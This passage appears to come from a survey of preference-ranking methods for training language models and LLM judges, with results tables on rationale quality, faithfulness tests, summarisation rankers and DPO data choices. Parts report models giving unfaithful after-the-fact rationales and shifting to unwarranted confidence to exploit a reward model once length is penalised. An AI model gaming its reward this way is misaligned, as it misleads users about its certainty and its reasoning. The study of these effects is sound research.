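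Imitation added less than two points on every task. Ye and colleagues explain this with two example judgements, "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" and the same sentence with the numbers swapped. Each is right for some questions, so a model that imitates them may mostly learn the phrasing they share. A model trained on a right and a wrong judgement of the same question has to learn how they differ.

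Training on the hinted pairs raised accuracy on creative writing by 11 points. The rationales in those pairs are unfaithful by construction, because the hint determined the verdict before the model wrote any argument. Training on after-the-fact justifications can evidently still improve accuracy.

Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o score judgements from five versions of Con-J, trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 pairs. As the verdicts became more accurate, the rationales became more correct but less consistent with the verdicts. In one maths problem, soldiers had to build a 2,000-metre line in five days and had averaged 350 metres a day for the first three. Because of a subtraction error, one answer gave 700 metres a day for the last two days, while the other correctly gave 475. Con-J chose the correct answer, but its rationale described the wrong one as "straightforward and accurate" and didn't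 mention the error.

Ye and colleagues suspect that the verdicts improved faster because the preference labels covered only the verdicts. This is plausible, but the consistency scale was crude. GPT-4o compared the "emotional tone" of the reasons with the verdict and gave a middling score when the tone was unclear, so part of the decline could come from more neutral rationales rather than contradictory ones. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a later study of judges, also measures the consistency of critique and verdict separately from accuracy.

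Rationales from the trained versions still made the untrained model's verdicts more accurate, and the best version's rationales helped about as much as GPT-4o's. However, a rationale usually reveals which verdict it supports, so the untrained model may have copied that verdict without following the argument.

Ye and colleagues also trained a version that gave only verdicts. On ordinary test questions it was about as accurate as the version with rationales, which suggests that Con-J didn't need its rationales to reach its verdicts. But the rationales helped when the training data was misleading. If enough of the preferred answers in training were longer or had a certain style, the version without rationales did significantly worse than the one with them on test questions where that pattern was reversed.

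### Ranking solutions by their final answer

A correct answer to a maths problem is less likely to be luck, because a random number is rarely right. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ranked solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, only by whether the final number was correct. Llama-2-70B-Chat generated 30 solutions to each training problem. They formed ten pairs per problem and trained the model with DPO plus an imitation loss on the chosen solution, with the loss divided by the solution's length. The trained model then generated the next round's candidates and served as that round's reference policy.

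| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Imitation of the reference solutions | 63.5% |
| Imitation of the model's own correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO without the imitation term | 61.8% |
| DPO with the imitation term, one round | 73.1% |
| Two rounds | 78.0% |
| Three rounds | 81.1% |
| Four rounds | 81.6% |

Without the imitation term, DPO did worse than either kind of imitation, although it used the same pairs as the first full round. The correct solutions became less probable during training, another case of likelihood displacement. Starting DPO from a model that had already imitated the correct solutions didn't help (60.3%), so the imitation had to continue alongside the ranking. Imitation alone, however, raised the probability of the incorrect solutions almost as much as that of the correct ones.

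On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, one round of DPO with an imitation term raised accuracy from 12.5% to 17.7%, only slightly above the 16.8% from imitating correct solutions. DPO without the imitation term left accuracy at 12.4%.

The most relevant test for correct answers reached by luck was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that usually have four options. A guess is right about a quarter of the time, which Pang and colleagues note adds noise to the preference pairs. Accuracy still rose from 77.8% to 86.7% over three rounds. They conclude that the method seems robust to this noise, but they tested this only through accuracy. A model could have learned some bad arguments from lucky answers and still chosen the right option more often.

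*Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024) took its preferences from a tree search, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning. Training on these preferences raised performance by 4.3% on average across seven data sets and did better than imitating the reasoning found by the search. The search can provide preferences between individual steps, so a good step isn't necessarily rejected because the conclusion is bad.

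### Learning from a stronger model's reasoning

Developers often train small models on reasoning written by larger ones. The usual method is imitation, and in Niu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CoTD-PO*, ranking replaced only half of it. The small model, the student, still imitated rationales from GPT-4o. It then wrote eight answers of its own to follow each rationale, and a reward model trained on the teacher's preferences scored them. If *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *y*ᵢ, *c* is the teacher's rationale and τ is an adjustable exponent, the loss on the answers is:

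$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_i w_i \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x, c)^{\tau}}{\sum_j p(y_j \mid x, c)^{\tau}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The student learns to divide its probability among them in these proportions, so the loss depends on how far apart the scores are as well as their order.

Niu and colleagues tested the method on general instructions with Llama-3.1 8B as the student. LLM judges compared its answers with those of another model. The table shows its win rates on two sets of instructions:

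| Source of the rationales | Source of the ranked answers | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 20.9% | 21.3% |
| Teacher | Teacher | 34.3% | 35.6% |
| Student | Student | 46.7% | 42.5% |
| Teacher | Student | 53.8% | 49.5% |

Ranking the student's own answers instead of the teacher's made the largest difference. But replacing the teacher's rationales with the student's lowered the win rate by seven points on both sets. In that version, the student's reasoning received feedback only through its answers, much as in Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization. Here the student learned something from imitating good rationales that it did not learn from ranking by outcome.

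Both tests graded only the answers, so they don't show whether the student's rationales were sound. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't check the teacher's reasoning either, and that errors in it can pass to the student. *Enhancing Reasoning Abilities of Small LLMs with Cognitive Alignment* (2025) checks the rationales before training. Several language models criticise each one based on what a small model can follow, then rewrite it and verify the result.

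Teacher models also write incorrect solutions, which developers usually throw away. Xu and colleagues used them in a second stage of training. A 1.5-billion-parameter maths model first imitated 78,000 correct solutions, then trained with the team's weighted loss on 53,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem.

Imitation stopped improving accuracy after about five passes through the data, when it averaged 45.8% on five test sets. Training on the pairs raised the average to 49.5%. A similar model from DeepSeek scored 48.6% after training on 800,000 examples. Giving the incorrect solutions a weight of zero would leave only imitation. Lowering their weight from 0.8 to 0.5 or 0.2 reduced the best accuracy, so they seem to have contributed to the gain.

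A higher average could mean only that the model had become more reliable at solutions it already knew, so Xu and colleagues also measured the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts. This share rose from 56.7% to 66.7% on AIME 2024 and fell slightly, from 95.6% to 95.0%, on the easier MATH-500. This suggests that training hadn't narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

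The labels didn't identify the step where a solution went wrong. If a student learns from a 40-step solution with an error in step 38, the loss also lowers the probability of the 37 good steps before it. The correct solution in the pair may restore that probability if it uses the same approach. Like the other maths studies, this one scored the final answers and did not examine the reasoning.

### Ranking rationales that reach the same verdict

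Most judges since Con-J that explain their verdicts have also learned from those verdicts. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) used imitation for judgements that were correct whichever answer came first, and DPO with Pang and colleagues' imitation term for harder cases. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a family of judges, also trained with DPO and imitation, that scored highest on 10 of 13 tests. *JudgeLRM* (2025) found imitation insufficient and used reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used reinforcement learning with an outcome reward in *J1*, and their judge learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer for comparison and recheck the answers it was judging.

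A verdict provides no basis for comparing two rationales that both reach it. For its DPO comparison, *J4R* (2025) had a larger model judge each example 20 times. Where all 20 verdicts agreed, it dropped the rationales and trained on the verdict alone. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, instead looked for differences in quality among rationales with the same correct verdict. Their method, DeCert, scores each rationale from 0 to 1 in three respects:

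- Soundness: does the evidence support each claim, and does each conclusion follow from the claims before it? A conclusion can score no higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
- Coverage: does the rationale address the important differences between the two answers? A language model lists these without seeing the rationale.
- Decision support: are the verified claims enough to justify the verdict?

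The quality score *Q* is the cube root of the three scores' product, so one low score can't hide behind two high ones. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while an ordinary average would give 0.63. To combine quality with the verdict, DeCert uses:

$$Q_{\text{total}} = \frac{O + wQ}{1 + w}, \qquad 0 < w < 1$$

Here *O* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and *w* is the weight of the rationale. With *w* = 0.5, a correct verdict with a worthless rationale scores 0.67 and a wrong verdict with a perfect rationale scores 0.33. In the skiing example, A would therefore still rank above B. But if another answer combined B's argument with the right label, it would replace A as the chosen answer. If every candidate had the right label, A could become the rejected answer.

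Sun, Bai and colleagues trained two chat models on about 8,000 pairs, of which 3,000 differed only in the quality of the rationale. They compared these with models trained on pairs that they had selected by verdict alone. The table includes Con-J and J1. The JudgeBench score counts a verdict only if it is correct in both orders of the answers:

| Judge | Basis of training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
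|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J (7B) | Verdict | 65.6% | 39.1% |
| J1 (Llama 8B) | Verdict, reinforcement learning | 73.4% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Verdict | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Verdict and rationale | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Verdict | 73.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Verdict and rationale | 76.2% | 52.0% |

Ranking the rationales as well made the verdicts 3 to 4 points more accurate. J1 did much better than either Llama judge on RM-Bench but not on JudgeBench. J1 was trained on different data, so this isn't a clean comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning. On a third test, HelpSteer3, imitation alone raised Llama's accuracy from 63.9% to 70.1%, and DPO then raised it to 73.0%.

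The effect on the rationales was larger. Sun, Bai and colleagues checked them against lists of reasons that people had given, which DeCert never used in training. The rationales scored 0.206 before training, 0.221 after training without the 3,000 rationale pairs, and 0.262 after training with them. Training without those pairs produced only about a quarter of the improvement. However, the model trained with them also had more training data, so adding an equal number of verdict pairs to the other model's training would have made the comparison fairer.

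Sun, Bai and colleagues also edited one of the two answers to change an important point, for example by removing an error. Llama's rationales took account of the edit in 88.9% of cases with DeCert and 64.5% without it. For Qwen3 the figures were 93.4% and 87.2%. A rationale that repeats a stock complaint would fail this test, so the DeCert rationales seem to depend more on the text under review. But the researchers say their tests don't establish whether the rationales reflect how the model actually decides, so the verdict could still have another cause.

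### Testing whether the rationale produced the answer

Some scores that researchers call faithfulness measure quality instead. Mohammadi and colleagues trained models of four sizes on GSM8K, with DPO on existing preference pairs or with GRPO on the models' own samples. One of their scores was an LLM judge's rating of the reasoning. The other came from a program that checked whether the reasoning logically implied a reference explanation:

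| Training | Model size | Accuracy | Judge's rating | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.5B | 31.5% | 0.134 | 0.313 |
| DPO | 14B | 74.0% | 0.576 | 0.314 |
| GRPO | 1.5B | 25.0% | 0.120 | 0.476 |
| GRPO | 14B | 75.5% | 0.748 | 0.491 |

The two large models were almost equally accurate, but the judge clearly preferred GRPO's explanations. With DPO, the judge's rating rose with model size while agreement with the reference stayed flat. A judge can therefore rate explanations higher even when they are no closer to a known good one. Neither score measures what produced the answer, though. The differences between methods are also uncertain, because the study had only 200 test questions and used the same settings for every model size, and its three-billion-parameter models did worse than the smaller ones.

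A direct way to test a rationale's faithfulness is to change it and measure how much the probability of the model's answer falls. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 after its own rationale, and 0.85 when a row of dots replaces that rationale, the rationale contributed little, whereas a fall to 0.40 would show that it mattered. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, used this fall as a score. Besides inserting dots, they cut the rationale short, added a mistake or paraphrased it. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning, so it should leave the probability unchanged.

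They also used these tests as rankers. A model wrote several rationales for each multiple-choice question, and the one with the highest score became the chosen answer and the one with the lowest the rejected answer. For Llama-3.1 8B on science questions, the results were:

| Test used for ranking | Cut short | Added mistake | Dots | Paraphrase (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
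| Cut short | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Added mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Dots | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrase | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on added mistakes doubled the score on the added-mistakes test but did not change the score for shortened rationales. It also made the model more sensitive to harmless paraphrases. A higher score on one test is therefore weak evidence of general faithfulness. The scores also remained low. Even after the model was trained against rationales replaced with dots, making that replacement lowered the answer's probability by only 0.18 on average.

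Another test changes the model instead of the text, by making the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of the rationale and checking whether the answer changes. Ranking by this test carried over better to the other tests, raising scores on them in 47 of 55 cases. The test still covers only what the rationale mentions, so it could miss a hidden cause such as a suggestive hint.

Many of the improvements came from closer agreement between rationale and answer. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B chose "a spa trip" as a good way to improve health but wrote that the benefit was mostly aesthetic. Afterwards, its rationale linked the choice to a supplied fact about rest. The new rationale is also more convincing, so a reader couldn't tell from the text alone that it had become more faithful. Because people can't see the computation inside a model, Sun, Wang and colleagues didn't ask them to rate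 faithfulness.

Across all tests, DPO raised faithfulness by 0.020 on average, and imitating the chosen rationales raised it by 0.013. But on the science questions, imitation raised accuracy by 7.8 points and DPO by 6.3. These gains came from ranking rationales by faithfulness. Con-J and Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization instead ranked by the verdict or final answer, which can just as easily be right when the rationale is unfaithful.

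## How do the choice of candidates and the choice of ranker limit what is learned?

A ranking loss moves a model towards whatever separates the top-ranked candidates from the bottom-ranked ones. The model therefore learns any faults the ranker has, and it learns nothing about qualities in which the candidates don't differ. BRIO shows how much the ranker matters, because it ranked summaries only by their ROUGE overlap with the references, and people have since compared its summaries with those of other models.

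### BRIO and the faults of its references

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, collected 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from 2022. They summarised each with BRIO, with GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), and with T0, a general model that had learned many tasks by imitation. Three crowd workers read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst by their own standards. The table shows the majority votes, along with ROUGE scores from older test articles:

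| Articles | Model | Voted best | Voted worst | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | BRIO | 36% | 24% | 38.49 |
| | T0 | 8% | 67% | 35.06 |
| | GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 31.86 |
| BBC | BRIO | 20% | 56% | 49.66 |
| | T0 | 30% | 29% | 44.20 |
| | GPT-3 | 57% | 15% | 28.78 |

BRIO had the highest ROUGE scores and GPT-3 the lowest, but readers clearly preferred GPT-3. The BBC version of BRIO did worst, and a likely reason is its training data, XSum, which uses the first sentence of each article as the reference summary and removes it from the article. The reference can therefore contain facts that the remaining text doesn't mention, and a model trained to match such references learns to make up details. Crowd workers often gave misleading or incorrect information as their reason for voting against BRIO. Goyal and colleagues had replaced its output for about 30% of the articles, where it had written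 things like "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus", and the workers might have been harsher still if they had seen the original outputs.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, since GPT-3 is far larger than BRIO and learned from different data. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) also tested BART, the model BRIO was trained from. Crowd workers rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 5 in three ways: without seeing the article, against the article, and by similarity to the reference. The researchers also split each reference into small facts and had workers check which ones each summary contained.

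| Summary | Rated alone | Rated against the article | Similarity to the reference | Share of reference facts | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 37% | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 43% | 66.4 |
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 27% | 69.5 |
| Reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – | 54.9 |

BRIO's summaries contained more of the reference facts than BART's, so its higher ROUGE scores reflected a real change in content. Ranking had moved BRIO closer to the references, but people who judged the summaries against the article liked BRIO's and BART's about equally and liked the references least.

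The readers' ratings also have a weakness, because many workers may have rewarded longer summaries without checking them closely. Across twelve summarisers, the ratings against the article correlated at 0.93 with ratings from people who hadn't seen it, and at 0.88 with summary length. Length can't explain GPT-3's lead over BART, though, because their summaries were equally long.

### Ranking candidates by agreement

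If the references are unreliable, the candidates can rank each other. Lee, Goka and Ko (2025), in *BRIDO*, kept BRIO's loss but gave high ranks to candidates that resemble the other candidates. They reasoned that a fact stated in the article will appear in most summaries, while invented details will differ from one summary to the next. If *R* is the ROUGE score between two texts, *N* the number of candidates and *S*\* the reference, a candidate's score is:

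$$\text{score}(S_i) = \frac{1}{N-1+w}\Bigl(\sum_{j \neq i} R(S_i, S_j) + w\,R(S_i, S^*)\Bigr)$$

The weight *w* controls the influence of the reference. At zero, only the candidates count, and a very large *w* gives BRIO's ranking. The table shows results for a weight of zero. QAFactEval checks a summary's facts by asking questions about them and looking for the answers in the article, and GPT-4 rated factual consistency from 1 to 5:

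| Data set | Model | ROUGE-1 | QAFactEval (maximum 5) | GPT-4's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | PEGASUS | 47.18 | 2.05 | 3.62 |
| | BRIO | 48.86 | 1.96 | 3.68 |
| | BRIDO | 47.69 | 2.03 | 3.80 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BART | 44.24 | 4.55 | 4.42 |
| | BRIO | 47.74 | 4.07 | 4.45 |
| | BRIDO | 45.81 | 4.39 | 4.55 |

BRIDO beat BRIO on both measures of factual accuracy. It didn't beat BART on QAFactEval, but that measure gives higher scores to summaries that copy from the article, as BART's do. The references scored even lower than BRIO on it, at 3.46 on CNN/DailyMail. Some references open with an author's name that doesn't appear in the article text.

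After further tuning, GPT-4's ratings rose to 3.91 and 4.62. In these versions the reference had as much weight as all the other candidates combined. Ranking by the reference alone with the same settings gave 3.77 and 4.52, so about 40% of the improvement over BRIO came from other changes, such as the number of candidates and the margin. Ranking by agreement added the rest, 0.14 and 0.10 points, which are small gains on a five-point scale. No people rated the summaries.

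The method fails when most candidates make the same mistake. Suppose a mill closed in June and a model writes three summaries. The scores here are the average ROUGE-1 overlap with the other two:

| Candidate | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The mill closed in May | No | 0.85 |
| The old mill closed in May | No | 0.82 |
| The mill closed in June | Yes | 0.76 |

There is a real risk that the correct summary is ranked last, because one model writes all the candidates and its errors aren't independent. A habit such as BART's "click here" could appear in every candidate. Lee, Goka and Ko suggest taking candidates from several models, which would help with one model's habits but not with errors the models share.

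### Rankers that favour length

On average, LLM judges prefer long answers more strongly than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, examined cases in which people called two answers equally good but the judge didn't. The judges picked the longer answer in 68.7% of these cases, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. The bias depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer answers exceeded people's by 11.3 points, while Qwen2.5-7B's was slightly weaker than people's. The order of the candidates can also affect a judge's choice, as it did when GPT-4 judged summaries.

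A length penalty can counter a ranker's bias toward long answers, but it can also create other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens, so with λ = 4, a 300-token answer lost 12 points. The answers became shorter but expressed more confidence, and accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

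Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the other features that a reward model favours. If long answers and confident answers both earn extra reward, a model that can no longer gain from length can still gain from confidence. Expressing doubt also takes tokens, which may have contributed. A test on existing answers can't reveal the shift, because it appears only in what the model writes after training. None of 30 published methods for removing a bias from preference learning came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

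### Which candidates help summarisers

Even with a good ranker, some candidates are more useful than others. In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023), Adams, Nguyen and colleagues tested this on long summaries of hospital records, chemistry papers and biomedical papers. They kept the training method fixed and changed only which four candidates they took from a large pool.

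For relevance, meaning similarity to the reference, they used BRIO's ranking loss on summaries from two models. For faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source document, they contrasted two good summaries with two bad ones. The good ones were the reference and paraphrases of it. The bad ones were references with swapped names and numbers or invented passages. The table gives the average improvement in standard deviations:

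| Selection of candidates | Relevance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.110 | 0.128 |
| Largest differences in quality | 0.110 | 0.114 |
| Smallest differences in quality | 0.067 | 0.149 |
| Most probable under the model | 0.128 | – |
| Least probable under the model | 0.062 | – |
| Middling quality only | 0.024 | – |
| Improbable good ones, probable bad ones | – | 0.179 |
| Probable good ones, improbable bad ones | – | 0.083 |

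For relevance, the most probable candidates worked best, and large differences in quality worked better than small ones. No selection beat a random one by much, but a poor selection could lose more than three-quarters of the gain. For faithfulness, the most helpful candidates were bad summaries to which the model assigned high probability. These contain the errors the model is most likely to make, so there is more to correct.

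Relevance and faithfulness may not need opposite kinds of candidates. The difference could come from the losses, because the relevance loss acts on the probabilities of whole summaries, whereas the faithfulness loss acts on the model's internal representations. Adams and colleagues also describe their findings as trends rather than causal effects, since the most probable summaries tend to be more relevant anyway.

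Training for relevance often did little for faithfulness, and vice versa. Chemists marked errors in summaries of 25 papers and found an average of 3.24 per summary before this training, 3.10 after training for relevance and 1.90 after training for faithfulness. But they ranked the summaries from the model trained for faithfulness as the least relevant. Choosing candidate sets in which the more relevant summaries were also more faithful gave a compromise. The gain in faithfulness rose from an average of 0.022 across the relevance experiments to 0.151, while the gain in relevance fell from 0.094 to 0.049.

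### The quality of the chosen answer or the size of the gap?

A developer with a limited budget can look for better chosen answers or a wider gap between chosen and rejected ones. Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about which matters more, although both applied DPO to the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had been post-trained only by imitation.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the chosen answer dominates. For about 42,000 prompts, they had a reward model sort five answers into tiers from best to worst. They then trained on different combinations and measured LLM-judged win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

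| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

When the rejected answer was always the worst candidate, using a better chosen answer added up to 10.7 points. When the chosen answer was always the best candidate, changing the rejected answer made a difference of only 2.9 points. In a further test, using better chosen answers while keeping the gap between chosen and rejected answers about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening that gap with the same chosen answers added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

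Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers can be enough by itself to improve a model. They used no judge, and took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Before DPO, the Tülu model they trained was about as good as the 3B model, averaging 57.2 on eleven tests against 57.5. DPO on these pairs raised its average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the official Tülu 3 preference data, which had answers from much larger models and rankings by GPT-4o.

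A simpler experiment shows how a model can go beyond its chosen answers. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a three-section answer was preferred to a two-section answer raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to write more sections and didn't stop at three. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three sections left it almost unchanged.

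A formula from Pan and colleagues predicts this effect, although they used it to argue for the importance of chosen answers. If *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the distributions of the chosen and rejected answers, drawn independently, DPO's ideal solution is:

$$p_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose answers are simply good or bad, the model starts with 50% good answers, and β = 1. The formula then gives:

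| Good answers among the chosen | Good answers among the rejected | Good answers after ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 73% |
| 60% | 20% | 86% |
| 40% | 10% | 86% |
| 40% | 50% | 40% |

In the top row, the model improves even though the chosen answers are worse on average than its own. The middle rows show that improving the chosen answers can have the same effect as worsening the rejected ones. In the last row, the rejected answers are as good as the model's own, and the model's answers fall to the level of the chosen ones. The theory therefore supports prioritising the quality of the chosen answers when the rejected answers come from the model itself, but not in general.

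Pan and colleagues tested that case by pairing the best answers with fresh samples from the model. DPO on these pairs scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and imitating the best answers alone scored 35.8. They proved that the DPO and imitation updates are nearly the same when β is small, for the same reason that a simple version of SPIN is equivalent to imitation.

### Do the settings explain the disagreement?

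The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions, because both found that widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers brings little once it is large enough. Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and saw gains level off at a gap of about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. The gaps in the other study may already have been past that point, though it used a different scale. Very poor chosen answers do hurt, since Geng and colleagues also found that gains were smaller when the chosen answers came from a model much weaker than the one being trained.

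Geng and colleagues found little benefit from improving chosen answers that were already as good as the model's own, whereas Pan and colleagues found more. The choice of test may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues relied mainly on AlpacaEval 2, and the same improvements added only 0.7 and 2.8 points on GSM8K's maths problems. Pan and colleagues also picked individual answers with a reward model, which probably scores highly many of the same features as AlpacaEval's judge, whereas Geng and colleagues simply used the larger model's answers.

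High-quality chosen answers aren't essential even on AlpacaEval 2. The pairs from the two small Qwen models brought the Tülu model to 36.1, almost level with Pan and colleagues' 36.5, although the 3B model scored only 17.8. However, Geng and colleagues used over six times as many prompts. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that the value of a preference pair depends on the model and the training settings as well as on the data, which fits both sets of results.

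When the available answers were no better than the model's own, imitating them had no effect or made the model worse, while ranking still helped if there were worse answers to compare them with. In *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, further imitation of Qwen3 32B's reasoning made the model worse, but pairing the same reasoning with much weaker answers gave a useful training signal.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, used a three-billion-parameter model to generate rejected solutions to reasoning tasks and increasingly capable models to generate the chosen ones. Scores on maths, the subject of the training data, barely changed, but scores on science and programming rose steadily. They attribute the gains to the wider gap between chosen and rejected solutions, but the chosen solutions also got better each time, so this design can't separate the two explanations.

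In another test, Lee, Zhou and colleagues ranked pairs of solutions from one model, covering every combination of right and wrong final answers. Maths accuracy rose from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even with reversed pairs, where the wrong solution was ranked above the right one. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the reasoning. The gains from reversed pairs could also mean that some of the improvement had little to do with the ranking. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, reversed pairs did harm.

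### Candidate sets that teach little

If the chosen and rejected answers have the same distribution, the ratio in the DPO formula is one and the ideal model is the original. In practice, training on similar answers can make the model worse. Geng and colleagues found that training Tülu to prefer Qwen 72B's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model lowered its scores. Both kinds of answer were much better than Tülu's own, and both became less probable during training, so the model may have been unlearning good behaviour. Partial orderings such as RESCUE's avoid some pairs of similar answers.

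**Candidates that are all bad.** Weak answers can be useful, but only if the ranker can find a meaningful difference between them. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) paired answers from larger and smaller models on search and reasoning tasks. A check of the final answer could separate only 17.6% to 23.6% of the pairs, mostly because both answers were wrong. The remaining pairs may still have differed in their reasoning, but nobody checked whether the larger model's reasoning was better. Training a stronger model to prefer a seven-billion-parameter search model's answers to those of a three-billion-parameter model from the same family did not improve it.

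**Candidates that a surface feature can separate.** A model can lower the ranking loss by learning any feature that predicts which answer is chosen, including its formatting. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well this works when one model always writes the chosen answers and another the rejected ones. If the two models use a feature in shares *p*₊ and *p*₋ of their answers, a rule that looks only at this feature picks the chosen answer with accuracy:

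$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_+ - p_-|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, a rule that uses bullet points to tell which model wrote an answer is right 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference in style stays the same. If one model uses more bullet points in maths and the other uses more in programming, their overall shares may match even though bullet points still predict the label within each subject.

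Curci and colleagues then trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on preference data. Data from many models, ranked by an LLM judge, raised its average score on four tests by 4.80 points, while data from fixed pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Geng and colleagues had succeeded with a fixed pair on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but they used different generators, so it is unclear whether the size of the trained model or the choice of pair explains the different results. Using more generators, even without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested.

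*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) points out that a model also stops learning early from pairs that are easy to tell apart, because DPO's updates weaken as the gap grows. At a scaled gap of 5, they are about 75 times weaker than at the start. A model that reaches this gap through formatting alone has little left to learn from the pair about quality. When one model writes all the candidates, as in BRIO or in training on on-policy data, differences between authors can't reveal which answer is preferred. A surface feature then predicts the ranking only if the ranker favours it or if better answers tend to have it.

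## Is a reference answer more useful for judging outputs than for imitation?

Showing an LLM judge a reference answer can make it more reliable. The references can then be used for both imitation and judging outputs, as in BRIO. For open-ended instructions, the evidence so far suggests that imitation helps more and that judging adds a further gain. For questions with a short final answer that a program can check, judging is usually far more useful than imitation.

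### One set of references, several uses

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, used the same references in both ways. They took 60,000 instructions from UltraFeedback and had DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, write a reference answer to each, which cost about 40 dollars. They then trained two smaller models in two stages:

1. The model imitated the references.
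2. The resulting model wrote five answers to each instruction. A ranker ordered them, and DPO trained the model to prefer the best to the worst.

The runs of the second stage differed only in the ranker. Two of the rankers, ROUGE and BERTScore, measured similarity to the reference. In two other runs the model judged its own answers, with the reference in one and without it in the other. It compared all ten pairs of answers to each instruction, which came to 600,000 judgements. The last ranker was ArmoRM, a reward model that needs no reference but was trained on preference data.

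The table gives win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval (AE) and Arena-Hard (AH). GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, AE | Llama-3-8B, AH | Qwen2.5-7B, AE | Qwen2.5-7B, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| DPO with ArmoRM, no imitation stage | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| Imitation of the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
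| Imitation, then ranking by ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Imitation, then ranking by BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Imitation, then ranking by the model, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, then ranking by the model with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Imitation, then ranking by ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

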